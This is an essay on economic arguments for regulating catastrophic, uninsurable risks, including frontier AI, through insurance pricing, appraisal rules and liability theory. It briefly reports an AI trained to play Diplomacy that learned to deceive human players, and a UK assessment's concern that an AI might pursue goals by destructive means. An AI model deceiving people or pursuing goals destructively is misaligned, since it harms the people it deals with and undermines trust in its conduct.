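# Market-failure arguments for regulating catastrophic and uninsurable risks, and their use for frontier AI

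## Market failure, catastrophic risk and what makes a risk insurable

Market failure is the usual reason economists give for government intervention. It means any situation in which free exchange leaves society worse off than an achievable alternative would. Pollution is the textbook case, and a less clear-cut one is catastrophic risk, a small chance of a loss far larger than those who cause it could pay for. Nuclear reactors, large dams and laboratories that handle dangerous viruses carry this kind of risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study by insurers and AI researchers, adds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

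Whether a market has failed and whether a risk is insurable are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Insurers can sell cheap cover in a market that works badly, and a risk can be uninsurable even in one that works well. The case for government action depends on both questions, although many people assume that action is justified if the firm that caused a disaster could not pay for it and no insurer would cover it.

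### Efficiency and the five usual failures

An outcome is efficient when no achievable change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Few real policies pass such a strict test, so economists often ask the looser question of whether the winners gain more than the losers lose.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, restates the standard result that care is at its efficient level when the cost of a little more precaution equals its benefit to society. Some risk can remain at that level, because further precaution would cost more than the harm it prevents. Economists usually list five reasons why a market might provide less care than this, leaving risks that would be worth reducing.

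An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not involved in the transaction. For example, when a factory pollutes a river, farmers downstream bear the loss. With a catastrophic risk, a laboratory might consider the danger to its own staff and budget but not to people on other continents who could catch an escaped virus.

Nobody can be excluded from using a public good, and one person's use does not leave less for others. A flood wall protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to contribute, so private buyers tend to fund too little protection. Research on running a dangerous technology safely can be underfunded in the same way, because rivals can copy the results without paying for them.

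Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above the competitive level, as the only petrol station on a long road can. In catastrophe insurance, the few large reinsurers, which insure insurers, might have this power. Froot (2001), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, lists it among the most likely explanations for the high price of catastrophe cover. Froot and O'Connell, in *On the Pricing of Intermediated Risks*, studied American catastrophe reinsurance from 1970 to 1994 and concluded that market power did not fully explain the price, and that reinsurers' high cost of capital also seemed to matter.

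Imperfect information means that one or both sides of a bargain cannot judge what is on offer. Someone who buys a used car does not know how the last owner drove it. People who live beside a chemical plant may be unable to tell whether its managers have neglected safety, and the managers themselves may not know the danger of a disaster that has never happened.

A co-ordination failure arises when each person acts sensibly but everyone ends up worse off. When one spectator at a concert stands up to see better, the people behind do the same, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. Similarly, competing developers of a risky technology might each be willing to spend another six months on testing if the others did too, but be afraid to do it alone.

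Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, adds some narrower distortions to this list. One is the judgment-proof firm, whose assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. Another is "charity hazard", the tendency to take less care when expecting a government bailout.

### How an insurer prices a risk

An insurer collects a fee, the premium, from many people and pays the few who suffer a loss. To stay in business it has to charge roughly this:

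Premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of holding capital against a bad year

The expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Expenses include sales, administration and claims handling. Capital is money that investors leave at risk so that the insurer can still pay when claims exceed premiums, and they want a return for that. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, divide the premium slightly differently, separating a charge for ordinary fluctuations in losses from a charge for the insurer's uncertainty about its own estimates.

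For most household risks the capital term is small. In a town of 10,000 houses, each worth $200,000 and each with a 1 in 100 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is $2,000 a house, or $20 million in total. If the fires are independent, about 100 houses burn in an average year, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Even in a 1-in-200 bad year, only about 126 houses burn, at a cost of about $25 million. If investors want 10 per cent a year on the capital they put at risk, the insurer can cover that bad year by adding about $47 to each premium, leaving expenses aside. The average loss varies less as an insurer pools more independent risks, a principle statisticians call the law of large numbers.

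Now suppose that the houses stand so close together that they all burn or none does, again with a chance of 1 in 100 a year. Each owner's risk and expected loss are unchanged, but the insurer must now be able to pay out $2 billion. A premium of $20,000 a house would raise $200 million a year. Investors would have to put up the other $1.8 billion, and their 10 per cent return on it would be $180 million a year. Each owner would pay ten times the expected loss, or a tenth of the value of the house, every year, so hardly anyone would buy the insurance.

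A reinsurer that covered 100 such towns, far enough apart that their fires were independent, would need funds for only four of them in a 1-in-200 year, and on the same assumptions the premium would fall to about $2,550. The single town is hard to insure because its insurer has no other risks of the same size to set against it. If the possible loss were as large as a national economy, no insurer anywhere would have other risks of that size.

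Real disasters mostly lie between independent fires and one great fire, and even slight dependence between losses has a large effect. Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, calculated how much an insurer of 10,000 policies would have to charge if the losses were slightly correlated. Correlation runs from 0 for independent losses to 1 for losses that always coincide. They used the same 1 in 100 chance of loss and required the insurer to survive all but the worst year in 200, a standard then in draft for European insurers. They also asked which homeowners would gain from buying full cover at that price. The last row of the table extends their calculation to the single fire.

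| Correlation between any two houses | Houses lost in a 1-in-200 year | Price as a multiple of expected loss | Share of wealth in the house at which full cover is worth buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 1.26 | 37.5% to 98.8% |
| 0.001 | 185 | 1.85 | 75.5% to 98.2% |
| 0.01 | 358 | 3.58 | none |
| 1 (one fire burns all) | 10,000 | 100 | none |

These multiples are higher than the prices in the example above because Kousky and Cooke assume that a single year's premiums must cover all the losses of a bad year, without outside investors. They also assume that a homeowner buys either full cover or none, whereas real buyers can buy partial cover. The direction of the result does not depend on either simplification. A correlation of 0.01 is enough to nearly triple the price, even though it is too small to notice in the records of two houses.

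Under a solvency rule of this form, an insurer may be unable to pay claims from a very rare catastrophe. If the great fire came once in 250 years rather than once in 100, an insurer that prepared only for the 1-in-200 year could comply with the rule while holding no capital against the fire, and go bankrupt when it happened.

### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers have long used checklists to decide which risks they can take. Baruch Berliner published the best-known one in 1982. Biener and Eling group its nine criteria as actuarial, market or societal.

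| Criterion | What it requires, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Randomness (actuarial) | Losses strike by chance and independently, and the insurer can estimate how often |
| Maximum possible loss (actuarial) | The insurer could pay for the worst single event and survive |
| Average loss (actuarial) | A typical event costs a moderate amount |
| Loss exposure (actuarial) | Berliner: losses occur often. Biener and Eling: the pool of similar risks is large |
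| Information (actuarial) | Buyers do not know much more about their own risk than the insurer, or grow careless once they have cover |
| Premium (market) | Berliner: the insurer earns a sufficient return on capital. Biener and Eling: the price covers costs and buyers can afford it |
| Cover limits (market) | The cap on payouts protects the insurer and still leaves a policy worth having |
| Public policy (societal) | Cover fits society's values and does not, for example, reward crime. Biener and Eling add: the services it pays for, such as health care, are available |
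| Legal restrictions (societal) | The law lets insurers sell the cover and is reasonably stable |

Biener and Eling changed three of the criteria (loss exposure, premium and public policy) to suit insurance for people on low incomes, and the change to loss exposure also matters for catastrophes. Berliner asked for frequent losses. Biener and Eling object that when losses are frequent, the cost of settling claims can push the premium above the benefit, so they ask for a large pool instead. A nuclear accident fits neither version well, because it is rare and there are only a few hundred reactors to pool.

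The nine criteria are better read as factors that can raise the price of insurance than as requirements a risk must meet. Insurers can charge a higher premium when a risk is hard to estimate and set a lower cap on cover when the maximum loss is large, and up to a point customers will still buy. The industry currently disagrees about how well AI meets the criteria. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that generative AI fails three of them outright.

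### Fat tails, dependence and missing knowledge

Berliner's actuarial criteria assume that average losses stabilize as records accumulate, but for many disasters they do not. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, observe that catastrophes are rare but their losses tend to have fat tails. A loss distribution has a fat tail when extreme losses, though rare, are frequent enough to dominate the average.

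Kousky and Cooke's working definition of a fat tail is that, for large enough x, the probability that the loss exceeds x is k·x^(−α), where k is a constant and α, the tail index, measures how thin the tail is. With an index of 2, a loss ten times as large is one hundredth as likely. In a thin tail, the probability falls far faster. In the town with independent fires, a year with 150 fires instead of the usual 100 would come less than once in 100,000 years.

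When the index is 2 or below, the variance is infinite. The average of past losses then never becomes a stable guide, however many years of data it includes, and pooling no longer thins the tail. When the index is 1 or below, the expected loss is also infinite, so the premium formula has no finite first term. Actual losses are finite because there is only so much to destroy, so in practice this means that the true average depends mostly on events larger than any on record.

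American flood insurance seems to be past the first threshold. Kousky and Cooke examined flood claims by county from 1980 to 2006, scaled by local income, and found a pattern that suggests infinite variance. Adding up claims from random groups of 50 counties did little to thin the tail, whereas groups of ten were enough for crop loss payments. The test relies on the shape of a graph rather than a formal estimate, so it provides evidence about the kind of tail but does not measure it.

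Dependence between losses is a separate obstacle to insurance. Two types of loss can be nearly unrelated in ordinary years but occur together in the worst ones, which Kousky and Cooke call tail dependence. Rivers can flood without high winds, and many storms bring wind without flooding, but a severe hurricane brings both. Florida's wind and flood claims from 2002 to 2006 show this pattern. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 also led to claims on cargo, floating casino, health and life policies, which earlier disasters had mostly not affected.

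Small correlations also grow when insurers add risks together. The average correlation between flood claims in two randomly chosen American counties was 0.04, and for nine pairs in ten it was indistinguishable from zero. Between two groups of 100 counties the average was 0.23, and between groups of 500 it was 0.71. An insurer that took on policies all over the country would therefore have spread its risk much less than the correlations between single counties suggested. AI has a plainer source of correlated losses. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

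Insurers also worry that buyers know things about their own risk that the insurer does not. This leads to adverse selection, in which the people who know they run a high risk are the most eager to buy. Claims rise, the insurer raises the premium, safer customers leave, and claims per customer rise again. Moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss, also raises claims. Both problems are less severe for natural disasters, because a homeowner knows no more than the insurer about when the next earthquake will come and cannot cause it. But a firm that builds and operates a new technology knows more than any insurer about its own safety tests, and it decides how much care to take.

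Sometimes nobody knows how likely an accident is. If experts' estimates for a $10 billion accident range from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 100, the expected annual loss is between $10 million and $100 million, and a cautious insurer will price near the top of that range. A buyer who believes the lower estimate will refuse to pay a premium about ten times the expected loss. Both may be acting reasonably. Insurers can also set premiums too low, in which case cover sells well until a disaster happens.

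### Why cover disappears even where insurers could price it

The obstacles to insurance discussed so far come from the risk itself. The economists Dwight Jaffee and Thomas Russell argued over a decade of work that, for natural disasters, much of the difficulty lies in the insurance industry and the rules around it. *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?* (Jaffee and Russell 2005) considers a flood that does $50 billion of damage once in 100 years. The expected loss is $500 million a year, and American property insurers then had a capacity of about $400 billion, not counting foreign reinsurers. On those figures insurers appear able to cover the flood, so the absence of cover is puzzling.

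Insurers have repeatedly sold catastrophe cover readily, often at very low prices, and then withdrawn it almost immediately after a disaster. Private flood insurance was sold in the United States until the Mississippi floods of 1927. Earthquake cover in California collapsed after the Northridge earthquake of 1994, hurricane cover in Florida after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, and terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001. Reimer's *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets, and Uninsurable Risk*, a synopsis of an article by Jaffee and Russell, reports that after Northridge 93 per cent of California's home insurers left the market or set strict limits on what they would sell. A disaster may well teach insurers that they had underestimated the risk, which would explain a higher price, but Jaffee and Russell see the refusal to quote any price as closer to panic.

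*Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (Jaffee and Russell, 1996) traces the difficulty of insuring catastrophes to capital. Premiums come in steadily each year, but a single loss may exceed decades of them, so an insurer needs a large fund from the first day. The paper gives four reasons why American insurers did not build one. Accounting rules prevented them from setting aside reserves for disasters that had not yet happened. The tax system gave them no incentive to save for one. Managers feared that holding a lot of cash would attract a takeover. And state regulators were reluctant to approve higher rates for firms that looked rich.

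At least three of these four obstacles come from public rules or the people who apply them, which complicates the case for intervention. If tax and accounting rules stop private insurers from offering cover, the obvious remedy is to change those rules rather than set up a government insurer to address a problem the government helped cause.

It is less clear how far the argument extends beyond natural disasters. The industry's $400 billion in capital also had to back every other policy it had sold. Jaffee and Russell cite an early estimate that put the economic losses from Katrina above $125 billion, two and a half times the loss from their hypothetical flood. The argument also requires at least a rough probability and a loss that the industry could pay several times over. It is persuasive for a hurricane, but it gets weaker as the possible loss approaches everything insurers own.

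### Four meanings of "uninsurable"

People use the word for at least four situations, and each has different implications for policy.

Some insurable risks go uninsured because those at risk choose not to buy cover that is available at a reasonable price. They may be rich enough to absorb the loss, underrate the danger, or expect the government to help afterwards. A company may also decline cover because it cannot lose more than it owns. Whether the choice is a problem depends on who bears the loss.

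Some risks are insurable only at a high price, because the capital term in the formula, or doubt about the probability, raises the premium far above the expected loss. Froot found that catastrophe reinsurance premiums were well above their actuarial value. Those who buy partial cover, or none, may be making a sound decision, as the homeowners in Kousky and Cooke's model do.

A risk is privately uninsurable when no insurer offers cover near the size of the possible loss at a price buyers will pay. Insurers may cover the lower layers of a risk but not the top. Froot found this pattern in the reinsurance contracts he studied, which left out the largest events even though, according to insurance theory, companies should cover those first. A state may be able to cover more because it can borrow after the disaster and repay the debt from taxes over decades, instead of holding the whole sum in advance.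 But taxpayers then carry a risk that investors would have demanded payment to bear.

Some risks are too large for even the state to insure. Insurance moves money from people a disaster has spared to people it has struck. If a war or pandemic ruins most of the economy, it also destroys the tax base that would have paid the claims. After an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, nobody would be left to pay or receive claims, so the only useful spending on such a risk is on prevention.

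### From missing insurance to a reason for intervention

None of these four conditions is by itself a market failure. If a house on a crumbling cliff has a one in three chance of falling into the sea this year, a premium that covers the expected loss and the insurer's costs will exceed a third of the house's value, and nobody will buy the policy. The market is still working, because the high price reflects a high risk and discourages people from building there. The capital term isn't a market failure either. Investors who commit money to cover a disaster can't use it freely elsewhere, and a premium that includes this cost is not too high merely because buyers dislike it.

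An argument for intervention needs a further premise about who bears the loss. The owner of the clifftop house bears it, knew of the risk, and probably paid less for the house because of it. If a company has an accident that ruins a region, most of the loss falls on people who never agreed to the risk and earned nothing from it. That is an externality whether or not insurance exists. Insurance is one way to make the company bear the cost, because a firm that must pay a premium in line with its risk has a reason to reduce that risk. When no insurer will sell the cover, that correction is missing. Any of the other four market failures could supply the premise instead, for example if neighbours cannot find out how dangerous a plant is.

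The case for stricter rules also requires that the activity go ahead without insurance. CSIS argues that for many American businesses an activity they cannot insure is in effect prohibited, because customers and partners will not deal with an uninsured firm. Where that holds, the lack of insurance limits the risk, possibly too much, and the complaint against the market would be that it stops useful work. That case is strongest when a firm can find investors and customers without insurance for its worst possible accident, and goes ahead.

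The last premise is that government intervention would do better than the market. This premise is necessary because a market has failed, by definition, only if something achievable would do better. A government faces many of the same difficulties as an insurer. It does not know the probability of an unprecedented disaster, and it knows less than the firm about the firm's precautions. Its intervention must reduce the expected harm by more than it costs, including the value of whatever it prevents people from doing.

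## What official appraisal rules require before a government regulates

Many governments require officials to check whether an intervention would do better than the market before ministers adopt it. In this check, called an appraisal, officials assess the reasons for the policy and its costs and benefits. Ministers can overrule an appraisal, but the rules for writing one determine which arguments officials must write down and which effects they count.

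The main British rules are in the *Green Book*, which the Treasury last updated in February 2026. Departments must follow it when they propose significant public spending, and should also use it for regulations. Regulations need a regulatory impact assessment, which explains why the government wants to intervene, lists the regulatory and non-regulatory options officials considered, and gives the main costs and benefits. The department should publish the assessment when the legislation goes before Parliament, so a British law on frontier AI would normally come with one.

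### The case for change

An appraisal begins with a "case for change", which explains why the government needs to act. Officials have to say why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the outcome themselves, so the burden of proof is on whoever proposes the intervention.

Officials usually meet the requirement to justify regulation by identifying a market failure. The Green Book lists the five standard failures: public goods, externalities, market power, imperfect information and co-ordination failure. Catastrophic loss and missing insurance are not on the list, so officials who want to regulate a catastrophic risk have to link it to one of the five.

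Danger to outsiders is an externality, and missing insurance could count as imperfect information. The Green Book gives the example of lenders who lend too little because they cannot tell which borrowers are creditworthy. An insurer that cannot tell careful laboratories from careless ones might likewise offer too little cover. But cover that is missing only because the risk is high, as with the house on the crumbling cliff, does not fit under any of the headings.

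UK government guidance defines market failure as a situation in which a free market cannot reach optimal efficiency. Almost every market fails by that definition, because no real market is optimal. Officials turn to the harder question of whether an achievable policy would do better only when they compare options, later in the appraisal. The guidance does not strictly require a market failure. It notes that economists often consider one an important rationale, and that politicians' priorities typically shape the case for change.

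Equity is a separate rationale, and a government could use it to justify a policy even if the market were perfectly efficient. Some policies aim at equality between groups of people or between places, and officials then analyse who gains and who loses. A government might object, for example, that one group profits from a catastrophic risk while another lives with the danger.

Officials also need a "theory of change", a step-by-step explanation of how the policy would lead to the intended outcome. For a law that requires safety audits, they would need evidence that the danger is real, that auditors can find dangerous faults, and that firms would then correct them.

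### Comparison with business as usual

Officials compare every option with "business as usual", meaning what they expect to happen without the proposal. This baseline has to include what firms and households would do anyway to pursue their own aims, and what public bodies would do with their existing budgets.

Suppose a proposed law would require ten safety tests, nine of which developers would run anyway. The law's benefits and costs are only those of the tenth test. The Green Book calls what would have happened anyway "deadweight" and what the policy adds "additionality". If competition would push developers to drop some of the nine tests in later years, business as usual should include that, and the law would then add more.

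Intervention looks more attractive the more dangerous officials expect business as usual to be, so exaggerating or understating those dangers distorts the appraisal. This is a particular problem for a disaster that has never happened. A forecast based on past records would show no losses, while one based on expert opinion might show almost anything, so the policy's estimated value depends on which forecast officials use.

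Officials then choose a shortlist of about five options from a longer list, which can include taxes, grants and public information campaigns as well as regulations. The shortlist includes business as usual and, usually, the least ambitious policy that would still meet the objective. A department that wants a licensing system should therefore have considered whether something milder would work.

### Rules that fit catastrophic risk badly

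Several standard rules in the Green Book suit policies whose effects are modest, arrive soon and stay inside the country.

The standard horizon for appraising a regulation is ten years after the starting year, compared with 60 years for roads, railways and new buildings. A short horizon does little harm when costs and danger stay constant from year to year, because it leaves out the same share of each. It distorts the result when firms pay for precautions now and the danger grows later. It also leaves out most of the lasting damage from a disaster near the end of the period. If a catastrophe in year nine ruined the economy for half a century, the appraisal would include less than two years of the loss.

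The ten-year horizon is a default. For policies with significant effects beyond 60 years, officials can agree a suitable period with the Treasury. The UK government gives vaccination programmes, nuclear waste storage and measures against climate change as examples, and says other relevant proposals can qualify. Sponsors of a law meant to prevent an existential catastrophe would have to request a longer period, but they would have a good case for one.

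An appraisal also covers only UK residents, with a few exceptions such as foreign aid. Less than 1% of the world's people live in the UK, so if a disaster harmed everyone on earth equally, a British appraisal would count less than 1% of the harm. This is a problem even for a government that cares only about its own citizens, because a precaution well worth its cost to the world can look too expensive to every country if each counts only its own share of the benefit. Protection from a global disaster is a public good among states, and the scope rule does not correct for that. The rule also excludes "potential residents", which probably means future migrants, but it leaves unclear how officials should count people who have not been born.

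The UK government tells officials not to use changes in gross domestic product (GDP) to compare options, because most proposals are too small to have a perceptible effect on the national economy. That reason makes sense for a bypass, but it does not apply to a risk that could ruin the economy. The rule matters less than it first appears to, because officials can still count deaths, injuries and lost goods and services directly. They can also mention GDP when they explain why the government should act. But they cannot count an avoided fall in GDP as the benefit of preventing a disaster, even though a GDP forecast might be the only estimate anyone has for a very large one.

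The UK government says that effects on national security generally cannot be expressed in money, although it accepts that reliable measures sometimes exist. Officials therefore usually assess defence proposals through cost-effectiveness analysis, comparing the costs of different ways to achieve a benefit without putting a monetary value on the benefit itself. They can use this to find the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, but not to determine whether that level is worth the cost. If officials treated an AI catastrophe as a security matter, they could leave the largest benefit of regulation, avoiding the catastrophe, out of the calculation and still follow the guidance.

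The usual "central estimate" is also a problem because it is the most likely value, and for a disaster with a 1-in-100 chance of happening, the most likely loss is zero. However, officials should also consider rare and extreme outcomes in proportion.

A department can still make the case for regulating a catastrophic risk under all of these rules. But each rule leaves part of the harm out of the main calculation unless someone argues for including it, while compliance costs are usually domestic, early and easy to express in money.

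### The American rules

In the United States, the main requirement comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It limits agencies to regulations that the law requires, that help to interpret the law, or that meet a "compelling need". The order's example of a compelling need is a material failure of private markets, as the EPA (2010), the American environmental regulator, points out in its guidelines for economists. An agency must also conclude that a regulation's benefits justify its costs.

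The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the president's office, explains how to do the analysis. OMB has issued such guidance since the 1980s, and since 2003 it has been called Circular A-4. The 2003 text listed three types of market failure: externalities, market power, and inadequate or asymmetric information. Public goods shared a heading with externalities, and co-ordination failure had no heading of its own. An American official who thought competition was forcing developers to skip tests would have had to describe the problem as an externality or a lack of information.

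The 2003 text accepted other reasons for regulation, including distributional fairness, privacy, personal freedom and better functioning of government. *Planners Paradox*, a commentary on the draft from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objected that agencies had previously had to explain which market failure they would remedy and could now rely on weaker reasons. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a later official guide to agencies' frequent questions, confirms that an agency can still base the need for a regulation on something other than a market failure.

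The same text contained a "presumption against economic regulation". Agencies had to meet an especially demanding burden of proof to justify price controls and production quotas in competitive markets, or uniform quality standards where disclosure or voluntary standards would be enough. The presumption also covered controls on who may enter an occupation or a line of production, unless they were indispensable to health and safety or managed a shared resource such as a fishery. A licence to develop frontier AI would be a control on entry, so an agency proposing one would have had to rely on the safety exception. The presumption would not have applied to a requirement to report accidents.

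OMB proposed a revision in April 2023 and published the final version, *Circular No. A-4* (2023), that November. Free-market critics thought the revision made regulation too easy to justify. Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, asked OMB to restore the presumption against economic regulation, which the draft had dropped, and to "grapple with political failure". The economist Kenkel, a former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, welcomed many of the updates but argued that the draft departed in important ways from standard benefit-cost analysis, which he regards as a tool for judging whether regulations fix market failures. Xie, in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, found that the final version still recommended distributional weighting, which counts a dollar more heavily when it goes to a poorer person.

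Other parts of the revision mattered more for catastrophic risk. An analysis had to cover a long enough period to include all the important benefits and costs, and agencies could not cut it short because the distant future was uncertain. In a new footnote on regulations that might prevent a catastrophe, OMB suggested that agencies might consider the long-run effects on others, including future generations, as well as the effects on the people the disaster would strike first. Agencies were also to assume a worsening baseline if they expected the harm to become more severe without the regulation.

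The revision also gave agencies more room to count harm abroad. They would still often focus on American citizens and residents, but they could include foreigners in the main analysis when that would encourage other countries to co-operate. Hay and Xie (2023), who compared the draft with the 2003 text, noted that the draft also encouraged agencies to count foreign effects when this would help them work with foreign regulators. This addresses the problem of every country counting only its own benefits. If American restrictions led other governments to adopt similar ones, an agency would have had grounds to count the benefits to the whole world.

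The Trump administration withdrew the revision in January or February 2025 (accounts differ) and returned to the 2003 text. Like the revision, that text calls for an analysis period long enough to cover all important effects, so the United States still has no equivalent of the British ten-year default. But agencies must again report effects abroad separately from the main analysis, and the footnote on catastrophes no longer applies.

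### How official assessments have applied the test to AI

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI regulation alongside the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). The assessment compared three options with a future in which the UK made no changes and the EU adopted its AI Act as drafted in 2021. It grouped its reasons for intervention under five headings.

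The first was a lack of information. People often do not know they are using AI, and neither they nor regulators can see how a system reaches its decisions. A business might buy recruitment software without knowing it is biased against some applicants.

Under "Misaligned incentives", the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology argued that competition may lead some developers to cut back on testing and correct faults only after release, because launching early gains them market share. It accepted that developers also have a reason to be careful, since they want customers' trust, but thought this too weak when customers understand so little about the product. The argument combines imperfect information with a co-ordination failure.

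The equity argument was about discrimination. If nobody can explain how an AI system chose between job applicants, it is hard to establish whether the choice broke equality law. The assessment did not apply this argument to people who bear the risk of an AI disaster without sharing in the profits.

The department's list of externalities included present harms such as manipulation and the environmental impact of training large models. It also included the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning systems able to work in any field that requires human-level intelligence. Someone might program such a system to do something devastating, or the system might pursue a useful goal by destructive means. The department concluded that it would be prudent to build the capacity to regulate these future risks.

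The last heading, "regulatory failure", refers to a failure of government. At least 18 legal frameworks already affected AI, and firms could not be sure who would be liable when a system caused harm. Simplifying the law might remedy this as effectively as adding to it.

The department therefore treated an existential risk as a reason for government action, which is unusual in a routine economic document. But none of the five headings concerned losses larger than a developer could pay or an insurer would cover. The closest was uncertainty about who could be liable, which would make liability cover hard for an insurer to price. Even if liability were clear, a company with no money left could not compensate victims.

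The existential risk also had no effect on the figures, which cover ten years.

| Option | Costs (£ million) | Benefits given a money value (£ million) | Net value (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existing regulators follow voluntary principles | 203.4 | 35.9 | −167.6 |
| 2. Existing regulators have a duty to consider the principles, with central support (preferred) | 387.0 | 35.9 | −351.1 |
| 3. A new AI regulator enforces binding rules in line with the EU's | 7,566.7 | 56.7 | −7,510.1 |

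The department put a money value on only one benefit, higher demand for AI products as public trust increased. It described the reduction in harm in words and expected the largest reduction under option 3. If a policy's main purpose is to prevent harm and the calculation gives that harm no value, the result will almost certainly be negative. OMB warned in its 2023 circular that net figures can be misleading when important benefits have no money value, and these figures are an example.

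The department preferred option 2, although option 1 and doing nothing would both have cost less. It said option 2 would give better results than option 1 and cost business much less than option 3. That may well be right, but the choice between options 2 and 3 depended on whether option 3's extra reduction in harm was worth about £7.2 billion, and nobody had estimated the harm.

The £7.2 billion is also a poor guide to the cost of regulating frontier AI, because option 3 covered AI of every kind. The department assumed that all 3,269 British AI businesses would act to comply, along with about 173,000 (40 per cent) of the roughly 432,000 businesses that had adopted AI. For option 2 it assumed that only 10 per cent of adopters would act, and it set the compliance cost for each AI business at a tenth of the option 3 figure. Much of the gap between the options therefore comes from assumptions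 about how many firms would act and how much each would spend. A law that applied only to the few companies able to build the most capable systems could cost far less in total, even if it demanded a lot of each one.

The modelling in *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* likewise focused on how AI businesses would respond to compliance costs and bans on certain systems, and how consumer trust and regulatory uncertainty would affect purchases and investment. These effects are easier to estimate than the probability of a disaster, which helps explain why they dominate the figures.

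The European Commission had a further reason to legislate that the UK did not share. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology noted that the Commission wanted consistent rules for AI across the member states, so that firms would compete on equal terms. That reason would apply even if AI carried no risk of catastrophe. The department also cited a study for the Commission, which estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion in 2025. In return, the EU expected less harm from AI and hoped that its rules would become the global standard.

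### From a market failure to a decision

After identifying a market failure, a government must still weigh the costs and benefits of intervening. The *Economic Report of the President* (2004) lists slower innovation and new barriers to competition among the possible costs of regulation.

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) stressed that the Green Book is not a test that a proposal must pass, and that ministers make the decision. A policy can be good value even when its measured benefits are smaller than its costs, provided that its unmeasured benefits are large enough. Ministers can therefore act on a catastrophic risk that no one can price, though they can also use unverifiable benefits to justify a weak policy.

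The Green Book's switching-value method makes such appeals easier to test. Officials can calculate how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be for the policy to break even, and then consider whether a benefit of that size is likely. In the British AI assessment, suppose an AI catastrophe would cost the UK £1 trillion, and ignore discounting and every other unmeasured benefit. Option 2 would break even if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe over ten years by 0.035 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,850. Option 3 would be the better choice if it reduced the chance by a further 0.72 percentage points, or about 1 in 140. For a loss of £10 trillion, both thresholds would be a tenth as high.

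On these figures, someone who thinks the danger is negligible will reject both options, and someone who fears a 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe might accept both. They would at least know that they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Each would also have to explain how the policy would reduce the danger, because option 3 is modelled on a broad law about everyday uses of AI and might do little to prevent the worst accidents.

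The type of market failure matters most when a government chooses between remedies. The EPA advises its economists to identify the underlying failure because it often suggests the best remedy. If buyers cannot judge how safe a product is, a duty to publish test results may be enough. If the product endangers people who don't buy it, publication alone gives them little protection. If the developer could never pay for the harm, letting victims sue afterwards would leave most of the loss uncompensated.

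## The case for regulating before harm occurs

A firm that expects to pay damages for harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm. Supporters of ex ante regulation (rules that apply before any harm occurs, such as licences, audits and safety standards) generally accept that this incentive works for ordinary accidents. They argue that it fails for the largest ones, because a court cannot take more from a firm than the firm has.

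Much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Accidents* (2005) starts with a firm that spends x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best level of spending for society minimizes the cost of precautions plus expected harm, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Its expected cost is then also x + p(x)h, so the level of spending that costs the firm least is also the best for society.

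Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts set the standard correctly, the firm meets it, because falling short would save a little money but expose it to liability for the whole expected harm. But a careful firm pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so liability gives it no reason to do less of a dangerous activity. An AI developer could meet every standard of care and still build a greater number of dangerous systems than society would want.

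### Shavell's four determinants

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell thought existing practice was broadly sensible, since courts deal with most everyday accidents while governments directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

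Liability has an advantage over regulation when firms know more than officials about the risks they create and how to reduce them. To write a good safety standard, officials must know what each precaution costs and how much danger it removes. Under strict liability, a court only has to establish the harm, and the firm compares the precautions itself. A frontier developer knows far more than any official about its training data, its unpublished test results and how its staff use a model before release. A negligence rule loses most of this advantage, because the court has to decide how much care the firm should have taken.

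Developers have less of an information advantage over regulators in judging how likely a disaster is. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Kolt gives examples of AI systems whose abilities surprised their developers. One system, trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy, unexpectedly learned to deceive human players. Developers find only the abilities they test for, and they cannot take precautions against a danger they have not noticed. Strict liability gives them a reason to look, but a regulator that collects incident reports from every developer might spot a pattern that no single company could see.

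### The judgment-proof problem

The second determinant, whether the firm could pay, is the main reason to doubt that liability can control catastrophic risk. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models accidents in which the harm exceeds the injurer's assets. A firm can lose no more than its assets, so it chooses precautions as if the harm were only that large. The fewer assets it has, the less it spends on precautions.

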